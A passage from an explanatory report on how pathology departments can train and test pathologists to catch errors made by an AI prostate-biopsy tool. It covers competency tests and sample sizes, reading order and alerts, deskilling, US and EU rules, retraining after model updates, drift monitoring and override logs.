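If the department's pathologists will see the AI's output from the start of each read, some of the practice should also show it first. Learners who always diagnose before seeing the output get no practice at searching a slide they know the software has not flagged.

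The teaching material should describe the 7% rate of harmful switches in Rosbach and colleagues' experiment as a share of all AI-assisted estimates. Casu incorrectly presents it as a share of initially correct answers.

Google's weekly summaries were apparently not enough as refreshers, and more of them are unlikely to help. The department could put the rule card inside the slide viewer and send everyone five new practice slides a month for the first three months, then five a quarter, with one or two AI errors in each batch. The simulator experiments tested people on the day of their training, so they don't show how quickly the benefit fades. The department's own refresher results will show whether a quarter is too long between batches. The department will also need to review the rules when there is a new version of the tool.

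### What a test of 12 pathologists can establish

A department can test whether each pathologist is competent with the tool. The test might use 40 unseen slides: ten with a taught warning sign and a wrong AI answer, ten with the same signs and a right AI answer, ten that the AI gets right but pathologists usually get wrong, and ten ordinary ones. For the third group, the organisers can use slides whose original report a specialist later corrected. An answer counts as correct if the final diagnosis is right or the pathologist orders the check that the rule prescribes.

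If the pass mark is eight out of ten on the slides with wrong AI answers, a pathologist who handles half of them correctly has a 5% chance of passing by luck, and one who handles 90% correctly has a 93% chance. The same mark should apply to the ten slides on which the AI corrects people, because otherwise someone who always overrides the AI would pass. A pathologist who is 90% reliable on both kinds of slide then has an 86% chance of passing overall. One or two of 12 such pathologists can therefore be expected to fail, and they should get a second attempt with new slides.

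A high pass rate doesn't prove that the course made the difference. The pathologists might have passed without it. To show an effect, the department has to compare the harmful switch rates of trained and untrained readers. The rate was 43% for the pathologist in the earlier example. If a course is expected to bring that down to 20%, the number of opportunities for a harmful switch that each group needs is

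n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, 1.96 sets the two-sided 5% significance level and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. With 0.43 and 0.20, this gives

n = 7.84 × (0.245 + 0.160) / 0.053 ≈ 60

Halving the rate of harmful switches would be a large effect. Detecting a smaller fall, from 43% to 35%, would require about 580 opportunities for such a switch in each group.

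Sixty sounds feasible. The department could train six pathologists now and six later, and test all 12 in between, with ten opportunities each. But the formula treats every decision as independent, and decisions by the same person are not. Some pathologists give way to the AI much more readily than others, so ten decisions by one of them provide less information than ten decisions by ten people. The usual correction is

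effective number = total number / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

where m is the number of opportunities per pathologist and ρ (rho) is the share of the variation that comes from differences between pathologists. If ρ is 0.05, the 60 opportunities are worth only 41, and each pathologist needs about 20 instead of ten. If ρ is 0.1, six pathologists per group can never be enough. With 100 opportunities each, their 600 decisions would be worth 55 independent ones, and however many slides they read, the effective number would stay below 6/0.1 = 60.

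An AI error counts as an opportunity only if the pathologist was right at first. The example pathologist was right on 70% of the slides the AI got wrong, so 20 opportunities would take about 29 AI errors. In the lung trial, pathologists were right on only 28% of such slides, which would raise the figure to about 71. Also, if all 12 people read the same few errors, one unusually easy slide can shift everyone's result.

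Comparing the same 12 pathologists before and after the course avoids some of these problems, since each serves as her own control. But they will also have gained experience with the tool in the meantime, and the department could not separate the effect of that experience from the effect of the course.

Adding pathologists helps far more than adding slides. With 30 pathologists in each group and ρ at 0.1, three opportunities each would be enough. Five departments of this size could run such a trial together. They would have to either stop trained pathologists from passing the rules on to untrained colleagues or randomise whole departments, and five departments would be too few for that. Hospitals that buy the same tool could at least agree on one test set and pool their results.

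### Reading order, alerts and second readers

A course will do more good if the daily routine gives pathologists a reason and an opportunity to apply it. The most useful addition is probably a rule that they record their own diagnosis before they see the AI's. The evidence for this rule is indirect. Rainey and colleagues had participants answer first but did not compare that order with another. Casu also favours the rule but calls it only a plausible strategy. The rule does, however, give the department a permanent record of harmful and helpful switches without a separate study.

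Requiring pathologists to read each case before seeing the AI's result delays reports. In the British evaluation, reports went out on average 30 hours sooner when pathologists read with the AI from the start. The rule is also harder to apply in departments that use the tool overnight to decide which slides need extra stains, because a stain that is already waiting in the morning reveals what the tool found. If a department can't apply the rule to every case, it could apply it to a random tenth of them and use those to monitor the rest.

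Committing to an answer may also make people stubborn, so the routine needs a way to reopen the question. The best-supported option is a prominent alert when the model's confidence is low, based on Qazi and colleagues' trial of accuracy warnings and a traffic-light signal. Casu suggests labelling low-confidence output "for review" and prompting the pathologist to verify it when it conflicts with their own answer. The alert has to be selective, unlike the "Verify" label that made no difference to Skitka's students.

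A low-confidence alert should also lead pathologists to check the tool's answer, not override it. If the department set its alert to cover the lowest-confidence group, as defined in the lung trial, and the prostate tool behaved similarly, each pathologist would see slightly more than one alert per working day. The tool's answer would be correct in about 15 out of 16 of these cases. That many checks is tolerable, but pathologists who don't know the proportion may start to reject good advice or stop checking.

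Some disagreements between the pathologist and the AI will remain after the second look. The department should decide in advance which of these go to another pathologist, because pathologists who choose for themselves will probably ask least when they feel most certain. Another opinion is worth the delay when only one of them finds cancer and a stain hasn't settled the question, or when the two grades would lead to different treatment. The workload should be manageable. At 15 slides per patient, 10,000 slides come from about 670 patients. If the British figures applied, pathologists would change a diagnosis or grade after consulting the AI in about 36 of these patients a year, and in nine the change could affect treatment. Conflicts in which pathologists kept their own diagnosis would add to the 36.

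The second reader should examine the slide without knowing the pathologist's or the AI's answer, since the AI's answer could sway her too. This part of the routine rests on judgement, and it doesn't help when the pathologist and the AI make the same mistake. Only the rule card guards against those shared mistakes, so its instructions for crushed tissue and the foamy variant apply even when neither the pathologist nor the tool flags a problem.

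Some experimental evidence supports limiting time pressure, since participants in Rosbach and colleagues' study relied on the AI more when they were hurried. AHRQ, the US agency for research on healthcare quality, points out that hospitals often introduce AI to reduce clinicians' workload, but that part of that reduction may come from clinicians reviewing its output less carefully. If a department raises its daily quota of slides in the week the tool arrives, pathologists lose the time they need to follow the department's rules. The department would do better to keep the quota unchanged until several months of logs show how much time pathologists save when they follow the rules.

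### Trainees and the upkeep of unaided skill

All of this assumes that pathologists can recognise cancer without help, but they may lose some of that ability as they use the tool. The best recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, where doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI at four Polish centres before and after the centres introduced it. Experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards.

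A fall of six percentage points within months is large enough to take seriously, but this was a before-and-after comparison, so differences in the patients or the doctors' workload could explain part of it. Colonoscopy also differs from reading a slide because the doctor has to notice the growth in a moving picture and can't easily return to it the next day. Casu lists pathology among the fields in which researchers have documented such a loss of skill, but cites no study, and AHRQ describes it as a concern.

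The precaution takes so little effort that this evidence is enough to justify it. If each pathologist reads one prostate session in ten without the tool, she reads about 83 slides a year unaided. The laboratory can still run the tool on those slides later the same day, before the reports go out, so that no patient loses the benefit of the tool. These sessions can also reveal a decline in the group's accuracy, but not in one pathologist's, because the margin of error on 83 slides is more than six percentage points. If specialists reviewed 300 of the department's 1,000 unaided slides, the margin for all 12 pathologists together would be about 3.4 points.

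Trainees who use AI from the start may never learn to diagnose without it. They have the most to gain from the tool, but the mammography experiment suggests they also have the most to lose from its errors. A supervisor checks and signs their cases, so patients lose little if trainees work without AI at first. The department could withhold both the AI's output and the course until a trainee reaches the typical baseline score of its qualified staff on an unaided test. After that, she should still write down her own diagnosis before seeing the AI's. AHRQ notes that people retain information better when they produce it themselves than when they only read it, which is a reason to expect trainees to learn more this way, although nobody seems to have tested this with trainee pathologists and AI.

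### What accreditation and law require

Departments in the United States have few specific duties to teach pathologists about AI errors. FDA regulates the manufacturer, and its rule for software that assists pathologists requires the labelling to describe the training recommended for safe use and the situations in which the device may fail or perform below expectations. The rule doesn't set a test for pathologists. The labelling is still the first document to ask for when compiling the rule card. The department should also compare the recommended training with what the vendor offers, because a session on menus and shortcuts doesn't replace practice in recognising errors.

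Many American laboratories are also accredited by CAP, whose inspectors work from checklists. According to Newitt (2026), the 2025 edition of the checklists, released on 9 December 2025, has a revised section on digital pathology, partly to keep up with developments in AI. The changes to that section that Newitt describes concern remote reading, such as how a report must identify where a pathologist read the images. None of them requires a laboratory to teach pathologists how a particular model fails.

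CAP's more detailed advice on AI is not binding. *Recommendations for Performance Evaluation of Machine Learning in Pathology*, a CAP concept paper by Hanna, Olson and colleagues (2024), proposes practitioner training and competency evaluation, among other measures. It states that laboratories had no formal guidelines for validating machine learning systems. *General Applicability of Existing College of American Pathologists Accreditation Requirements* (2025) concludes that the existing requirements can serve as general guidance for machine learning methods in molecular testing of cancers. Albert reported that CAP's guide to AI implementation was due to go to a journal in 2026. A laboratory that keeps each pathologist's test results, the slides used and the version of the tool should find it easier to meet the requirements, whatever form they take.

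The European Union's AI Act includes provisions on staff training, but the EU amended the Act in July 2026 and delayed the most relevant parts. Under the Act, the company that supplies an AI system is the provider, and the hospital that uses it is the deployer.

| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires | When it applies to a prostate tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Provider and deployer | Measures to support the AI literacy of their staff | Since February 2025, in weaker form since 27 July 2026 |
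| 14 | Provider | A system that people can oversee, with knowledge of its limits and of automation bias | From 2 August 2028 |
| 26 | Deployer | Oversight by people with the necessary competence, training and authority | From 2 August 2028 |

Article 4 used to require providers and deployers to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. The current text, reproduced in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, requires them to take measures to support its development, but not to guarantee any particular level in any individual. According to the preamble to the amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the stricter duty didn't suit every organisation and particularly burdened smaller ones. The law firm Cooley summarises the change as a shift towards support from the Commission and member states, but hospitals must still take measures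 of their own that take account of their staff's knowledge and the context in which they use the system. A general lecture on AI might well satisfy that duty, although even a 20-hour course was not enough to protect the physicians in Qazi and colleagues' first trial.

Articles 14 and 26 come closer to the course described here. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces their relevant passages, which the amendment didn't change. Article 14 requires the provider to supply the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its capacities and limitations, stay aware that they may tend to over-rely on it, and disregard or override its output. Awareness of this tendency is a modest standard, since students whom Skitka taught about commission errors still made them. Article 26 requires the hospital to assign oversight to people with "the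 necessary competence, training and authority" and to support them. The Act doesn't define how much training is necessary, so a record of passing a test on unseen slides would be better evidence than a certificate of attendance.

Two other provisions would help a department build its course. Article 13 requires the provider to describe in the instructions any known and foreseeable circumstances that may affect accuracy, which gives the department a first list of failure modes. Article 26 requires the hospital to keep any automatic system logs it controls for at least six months. A department that wants to compare switches from one year to the next would need to keep them longer.

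These duties apply only to high-risk systems. AI software for diagnosis counts as high-risk if the EU's rules for medical devices or laboratory tests require an independent body to assess it, as they do for most such software, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, lists 2 August 2028 as the date the duties take effect. Cooley notes that a model lawfully on the market before then can stay there without the additional obligations until its design changes significantly.

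Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act may never apply to pathology tools. In December 2025, the Commission proposed moving medical devices and laboratory tests to a different part of the Act. The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* explains that they would remain within the Act's scope but lose the high-risk requirements, although the Commission could reinstate some of these later. Article 2 also exempts products in that part from nearly all the Act's other provisions, including, on a literal reading, the literacy duty in Article 4. The European Parliament's health committee voted on the reform, which is not yet law, on 3 December 2026. The same day, the TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing and inspection companies, warned that exemptions from the Act could create new risks for patients.

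## Updating the training when the model changes

A course on AI errors describes one version of one model. Companies revise their models to fix known weaknesses or to handle new scanners and kinds of tissue, and a revision can immediately make part of the rule card wrong. The new version usually makes fewer errors, but pathologists may still sign out more wrong diagnoses with it because they have only been taught where the old version errs.

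### How a better model can lead to more wrong diagnoses

In an invented example, version 1 of a model makes errors in 100 of 1,000 cases, all of types that the department's course covers. Version 2 makes errors in only 70 of the same 1,000 cases, 30 that version 1 also got wrong and 40 that are new. Suppose the pathologists catch 80% of the errors their course prepared them for and 20% of the others.

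| Version and training | AI errors | Missed, of a taught kind | Missed, of an untaught kind | Total missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1, after the course | 100 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Version 2, same training | 70 | 6 | 32 | 38 |
| Version 2, after equally good training on the new errors | 70 | 14 | 0 | 14 |

If an update cuts the AI's errors from 100 to 70, but 40 of those are of a kind the old model didn't make, pathologists who catch 80% of familiar errors and 20% of new ones will miss 38 errors instead of 20. At these catch rates, the update increases the number of missed errors if more than ten of the 70 are new. When 40 are new, a briefing has to raise the share of new errors caught from 20% to 65% to bring the number missed back to 20.

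The figure of 38 assumes that the pathologists accept version 2's answers in the 70 cases where it corrected version 1. They may not, because the course taught them to be wary of those cases. If they still ignore the AI's answers there, and are still right only 80% of the time, they make 14 more wrong diagnoses, for a total of 52.

The last row of the table is also optimistic, because it holds only if all 40 new errors follow patterns a course can teach. If only 25 do, the pathologists miss 6 of the old errors, 5 of the teachable new ones and 12 of the other 15. The total of 23 is slightly more than with version 1. A department in this position has a good reason to stay with version 1 if the vendor allows it, unless the old errors did more harm to patients.

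### Compatibility

Software engineers call an update backward compatible if older programs still work with it. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, apply the idea to what users have learned about an AI. They imagine a doctor who uses a model to predict which patients will return to hospital. After a year, she has learned that she can trust its predictions for elderly patients. The developer then raises the model's accuracy from 95% to 98%, but the new version makes mistakes on elderly patients, and she still trusts its predictions for them.

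Their compatibility score is the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right:

compatibility = cases both versions get right / cases the old version got right

In the invented example, version 1 was right in 900 cases and version 2 is wrong in 40 of those, so compatibility is 860/900, or 95.6%. Any accurate model will score high on this measure. Even if all 70 of version 2's errors had been new, the score would have been 92.2%. If its errors had been unrelated to version 1's, the expected score would have been 93%, which is version 2's accuracy. A department should therefore compare the score with the new version's accuracy, and ask for the number of new errors as well as the percentage.

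The score also doesn't reflect what users know, but Bansal and colleagues' second definition does. An update is locally compatible with a user if the new version is right in every case where she trusted the old one and it was right. Suppose the 40 new errors were all on crushed slides that version 1 happened to read correctly. Compatibility would still be 95.6%, but the pathologists would already be checking those slides, so they would catch 80% of the new errors and miss 14 errors in all instead of 38.

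### An update in the middle of a game

Bansal and colleagues used the assembly-line game, in which online workers learn when an AI called Marvin misjudges an object, to test whether incompatible updates do harm. Each game had 150 rounds, and an update at the halfway point raised Marvin's accuracy from 80% to 85%. For some workers, Marvin's errors followed the same pattern as before. For others, the pattern narrowed, for instance from all blue squares to small blue squares, so they could still rely on Marvin for every object they had learned to trust it on. For the rest, the update introduced errors on objects Marvin had previously judged correctly.

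Compatible updates raised workers' scores. Workers who received the incompatible update scored lower than they would have with the old, less accurate Marvin.

The game's payoffs help explain this. Workers gained 4 cents for accepting a right answer and lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one. Over 100 objects, a worker who knew the original pattern could accept 80 right answers and earn $3.20. In the worst case, all 15 of the updated Marvin's errors would fall among the 80 answers she had learned to accept. If she kept to her old rule, she would then accept 65 right answers and 15 wrong ones, and earn 20 cents.

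Workers' scores dropped at the update, then recovered as they learned the new pattern of errors. Pathologists can't count on the same recovery without the game's instant feedback, although they will recognise some new errors on sight, which the workers could not. The experiment shows that an update can cancel the benefit of what people have learned, but the size of the loss in the game is only weak evidence of how large it would be in a laboratory.

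Bansal and colleagues also checked whether ordinary retraining produces compatible updates. They trained two types of model to predict reoffending, deaths in hospital and unpaid loans, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The larger training set improved performance in all six comparisons, but compatibility was only 40% to 76%. Successive versions of a commercial pathology model should be much more alike, because even the earlier version would be trained on far more than 200 examples. These percentages therefore don't estimate what a laboratory will find, though they are a reason to measure compatibility.

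### Penalising new errors

Developers can make updates more compatible. Training normally adjusts a model to reduce its loss, a number that grows as the model gives less probability to the right answer. Bansal and colleagues add a second term, which they call dissonance:

new loss = ordinary loss + λ × dissonance

For each training case, dissonance equals the ordinary loss if the old version got the case right, and zero otherwise. A case the old version got right therefore counts 1 + λ times as much as one it got wrong. With λ set to 1, training penalises a new error twice as heavily as an old error that persists. Bansal and colleagues also tried training the new version to imitate the old one's probabilities, but this also pushes it to copy the old version's mistakes.

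A larger λ makes the model more compatible but eventually less accurate. In the tests, the first gains in compatibility reduced accuracy only slightly, and later gains reduced it more. A hospital cannot set λ, because the company trains the model, but it can ask whether the company measures compatibility and whether it considered a version with fewer new errors.

*Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (Martinez, Gal and colleagues, 2020) showed that the penalty can also be tailored to individual users. This improved the balance between compatibility and accuracy by about 20% on average, and by up to 300% for some users. But tailoring is a poor fit for a pathology department, because 12 pathologists with 12 slightly different models could not share a rule card, and the laboratory would have to validate each model separately.

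### When the explanation changes and the answer does not

A new version of a model may give the same diagnosis as the old one but highlight different glands. *Watch Out for Updates* (Wang and Yin, 2023) tested this kind of change on its own. Online workers made a series of decisions with an AI that was updated halfway through. Everyone saw the same recommendations throughout, but the update changed the explanations, slightly for some workers and greatly for others. In one experiment, the workers judged whether mushrooms were poisonous, a subject most people know little about. In the other, they predicted whether borrowers would default, and had a better idea of which factors should matter.

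The workers noticed the changes, but Wang and Yin found no reliable evidence that the workers followed the AI more or less often. Their feelings about the AI did change. In the loan experiment, trust and satisfaction were higher when the new explanations better matched what people already believed, partly because of workers' impression that the model's accuracy had changed.

Pathologists have much stronger beliefs about tissue than these workers had about loans. If a new heatmap highlights the features a textbook would, they may conclude that the model has improved, even if its answers are the same. A department should therefore say whether an update changed the answers, the display or both, and should not treat a rise in reported trust as a sign that the update is better. The experiment doesn't show how people cope with new errors, because Wang and Yin kept the recommendations the same.

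### What to do when a new version arrives

No published study seems to have tested whether retraining pathologists after a model update improves their decisions. The procedure below is based on the experiments above and on reasoning, so a department will probably need to adjust it.

Before the first update, when the department adopts the tool and builds its first course, it should set aside a fixed set of its own cases with settled reference diagnoses, run the tool on them and save every answer and score. Some vendors will replace the old version without leaving customers a copy, so the department will need these saved outputs to compare the old version with the new one. A random sample of perhaps 1,000 slides allows a fair estimate of compatibility, and extra slides for each failure mode taught in the course show whether the warnings still apply. The department shouldn't give these slides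 to the vendor, because a model trained on them would perform better on them than on other slides.

When the vendor announces an update, the department asks for the change notes. It needs to know what the company changed, what new training data it used, which weaknesses it meant to fix and which kinds of case the model now handles worse. The notes are most likely to omit the last of these. Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2025), in *What Lies Beneath?*, point out that thorough testing can become impractical once an AI is part of a specialised workflow, and that users often hear little or nothing about updates as a result.

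The laboratory then runs the new version on the same stored images. It should not rescan the slides, since any difference could then come from the scan. A computer can list every case whose answer changed and compare both answers with the reference diagnosis:

| Old version | New version | Type of error | What happens to the rule card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Fixed | Withdraw the warning if the new version now does well on that whole kind of slide |
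| Wrong | Wrong | Persisting | Keep the warning |
| Right | Wrong | New | Look for a pattern, confirm it on other cases and add a rule |

In the invented example, 110 of the 1,000 answers changed, 70 for the better and 40 for the worse. Most persisting errors will not be on the list of changed answers, because the model gives the same wrong answer as before, so the laboratory has to pick them out separately. A persisting error will be on the list if the model gives a different wrong answer, such as calling a grade group 4 cancer grade group 2 when it previously called it benign. The rule card may then need to describe the error differently. Two pathologists can review the 40 new errors in an afternoon, mixed with some correct answers so that they don't see patterns that aren't there.

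A department needs more evidence than a few corrected slides to withdraw a warning. The card tells pathologists to favour their own answer on crushed slides, where they are wrong 10% of the time without AI. If the new version reads 30 crushed slides without an error, its true error rate on them is probably below 9.5% (the upper 95% confidence limit), and the department can drop the warning. The 30 must include slides the old version read correctly, because new errors can only appear on those slides.

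A briefing of about 20 minutes should be enough for a few changes, if everyone attends before the switch. For each new rule, the pathologists diagnose two or three slides with the new version and find out whether they and the AI were right. They should also see slides where an old warning no longer applies, because they will keep following a rule they have practised even after it is deleted from the card. Emailing the release notes is unlikely to be enough, since even Google's weekly summaries apparently were not.

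The retest can be shorter than the original test, with ten unseen slides showing new errors and ten of a kind that the old version often got wrong but the new version gets right. The earlier pass mark of eight out of ten can apply to each group. If the new errors follow no pattern that pathologists can learn, or if most of them fail the retest, the department has to decide whether to postpone the update.

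### How much to redo

Most updates don't need the whole procedure.

| What changed | What the laboratory checks | What pathologists receive |
|---|---|---|
| Interface, such as heatmap colours | A few slides, to confirm that the answers are the same | A note with pictures |
| Threshold for flagging a slide | The saved scores, with the new threshold applied | New figures on the rule card and some slides whose flag changed |
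| Scanner | The same glass slides, scanned on both machines | A note, or a briefing if the errors differ |
| Retrained model | The whole case set | A briefing and a retest |
| New use, such as another kind of specimen | A new case set | A new course |

The effects of changing the threshold are the easiest to predict. Lowering it adds flags and removes none, so it can cause new false flags but no new missed cancers. Raising it does the opposite. The laboratory can use its saved scores to count exactly how many flags would change.

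An interface change can alter the order in which pathologists read a case. If the new layout shows the AI's output as soon as the slide opens, pathologists no longer form their own diagnosis first. The department should then repeat the training exercises that depend on that order.

An update can add new uses. Albert reports that the Galveston pathologists asked Ibex to extend its prostate software to chips, the small, mostly benign fragments that surgeons remove in some prostate operations, and that the company is working on it. Rules learned on needle cores might not hold for chips, because chips come in large numbers and the pathologist's main concern is a small, unsuspected cancer.

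### Drift without a new version

A model can become less accurate even if nobody changes it. Matthew Hanna, who chairs CAP's AI committee, told Albert that some shifts are sudden and obvious, as when a hospital installs a new record system and the model receives data in the wrong format. Others come from small changes in reagents, staining or the patient population, and can build up gradually. At the University of Pittsburgh, where Hanna works, the laboratory keeps a standard data set with known answers and aims to check its models against it at least every six months. Hanna says pathologists have not yet agreed how often to run such checks.

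What a check can detect depends on what the laboratory feeds into the model:

| Material for the check | What a changed result suggests |
|---|---|
| The same stored images | Someone has changed the software |
| The same glass slides, scanned again | The scanner has changed, or the stain has faded |
| New slices from the same tissue blocks, stained today | Cutting or staining has changed |
| Slides from recent patients | Any of the above, or different patients |

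Rerunning the AI on stored images is the best way to catch an unannounced update, and a computer can do this every night. Stored images can't reveal a change in staining, because they show the stain as it was on the day of the scan. To detect a staining change, technicians have to cut and stain new slices, preferably from blocks with plenty of tumour, since a tiny cancer may not extend into the next slice.

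A change in the share of slides the tool flags is another warning sign, and it is easy to track because it requires no reference diagnoses. A department with 10,000 slides a year reads about 833 a month. If the tool normally flags 25% of them, it flags about 208, and chance alone will rarely move that number by more than 25. A month with 250 flags is a reason to investigate, though the cause could be a change in either the tool or the patients.

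A change in the mix of patients can make the rule card wrong even if the model and the pathologist both read each kind of tissue as well as before. In the earlier example with 20% cancers, the AI was right in 35% of the cases that it flagged and the pathologist read as benign. Suppose urologists start to biopsy only men with suspicious scans, and the share of cancers rises to 40%. The AI is then right in 58% of those disagreements, so a rule that the pathologist should trust her own reading would now be wrong.

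### What override logs reveal

After an update, a department will naturally watch how often pathologists overrule the AI, but this number can fall even as they accept more wrong answers. In the invented example, pathologists overrule 80 of version 1's wrong answers in 1,000 cases and accept 20. With version 2 and no retraining, they overrule 32 (24 persisting errors and eight new ones) and accept 38. A manager who saw only the fall in overrides would probably conclude that the update was a success.

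A rise in overrides may mean that the new version errs more often and pathologists are catching the errors, or that a briefing has made them suspicious of good answers. Sometimes people also disregard output that is correct but useless. Albert reports that doctors at Emory University largely ignored a model that warned of bleeding in the brain, because so many of its alerts concerned hospital patients who had probably just had surgery, after which blood is expected. A log of ignored alerts would have made that model look inaccurate.

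If a specialist settles the disagreements in the logs, the department can count harmful and helpful switches for each rule on the card, and see whether pathologists still override the AI on slides where the warning no longer applies. It should combine the logs of all 12 pathologists, because one person reads only about 70 slides a month and may overrule the AI on two or three. If the logs include times of day, the department can also study the sort of question that Judy Gichoya, a radiologist at Emory, raised with Albert: "How does Judy work at 3 am when she's tired?"

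To find the errors that nobody noticed, a department still has to review a sample of accepted answers. In the example, 2.2% of the accepted answers were wrong with version 1 and 3.9% with version 2. By the sample-size formula used earlier for testing a course, the department would have to review about 1,500 accepted slides from each version to detect that difference reliably. Running both versions on the fixed case set reveals the 40 new errors before any patient is affected, so logs can supplement that comparison but are a poor replacement for it.

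### What regulators ask for

In the United States, a company can include a predetermined change control plan in its application to FDA. The plan describes the intended changes, how the company will test them, and their benefits and risks. Once FDA has authorised the plan, the company can make the changes it covers without a new application for each one (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025). FDA published its final guidance on these plans in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025 as *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

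In the 2024 text, FDA recommends that the company tell users in the labelling that the product has such a plan and that updates may change its performance, inputs or use. After an update, the labelling should describe the change, the evidence for it and the product's current performance. FDA also asks how the company will tell users about differences in performance and known problems that the update addressed. It asks whether users can read the new labelling before they install an update or decline it, and whether the company has criteria for returning to the previous version.

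The FDA does not specifically ask for a list of errors that an update introduces. In one of its hypothetical examples, a company retrains a patient monitor to give fewer false alarms. The update passes if false alarms fall significantly and the monitor's ability to detect emergencies stays within a set margin of the original. An update that reduced false alarms enough but missed as many emergencies as before, including ones the original caught, would pass.

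FDA says that the company should describe how it will provide "updated user training", but only if this is appropriate to the change. In *Small Change*, Baumhardt (2025) interprets the guidance to mean that plans should address user training. The guidance is not binding and is addressed to manufacturers, so it does not require laboratories to retrain anyone. An authorised plan carries more weight, because a company that departs from it may be selling its product unlawfully. A department should therefore ask whether the plan commits the vendor to providing training.

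One change control plan in pathology covers AISight Dx, PathAI's software for viewing whole-slide images. PathAI (2025) announced on 30 June 2025 that FDA had cleared the software together with the plan. According to FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*, the plan allows PathAI to add support for more scanners and their file formats, more displays and more web browsers. To add a scanner, PathAI must run a clinical comparison study and test measurements and speed. For a new file format, it can instead compare images pixel by pixel, and 95% of the colour differences must fall below a set limit. By 2 September, PathAI had used the plan to add two Roche scanners, the VENTANA DP 200 and DP 600, according to MLO's *PathAI expands AISight Dx primary diagnosis clearance* (2025).

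Under the plan, users learn of a new scanner from the updated labelling, and FDA's summary mentions no retraining. That is reasonable for a viewer, which proposes no diagnosis. But extending the viewer to new scanners doesn't establish that a diagnostic model works on their images, because the model's scores may shift. Silberman, Parwani and colleagues (2026) recommend validating scanning and AI algorithms separately and studying whether results agree between scanners, in *Recommendation Statement for the Validation, Implementation, and Clinical Application of Artificial Intelligence*, written for the Digital Pathology Association.

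In the European Union, the manufacturer of a diagnostic tool generally needs approval from the independent body that assessed it before making changes that could affect its safety or performance. The AI Act also requires a new assessment when a company substantially modifies a high-risk system, except for changes the provider specified in advance to a system that keeps learning after release. These duties follow the same timetable as Articles 14 and 26, and the pending reform could remove them too. A significant design change would also end the exemption for tools already on the market. Article 26 requires overseers to have the necessary training, which can reasonably be read as training on the version in use, but neither Article 26 nor Article 4 mentions retraining after an update.

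The College of American Pathologists' *If/Then Statements* (2021) come closest to matching the response to the size of the change, although they cover slide scanning systems and not AI models. They call for full validation when a laboratory switches to a different model of scanner or a materially different use. For a replacement scanner of the same model, comparing images from the same slides is enough. A software upgrade from the same vendor needs anything from a quick function check to a partial validation, depending on how extensive and critical it is. For AI, Albert reports that laboratories must fully validate a tool before using it, even if the FDA has cleared it. These checks cover equipment and software, and none requires a laboratory to retrain its pathologists after an update. A department that wants early notice of updates, a list of new errors and the right to stay on the old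 version for a few months should therefore write these terms into its vendor contract.
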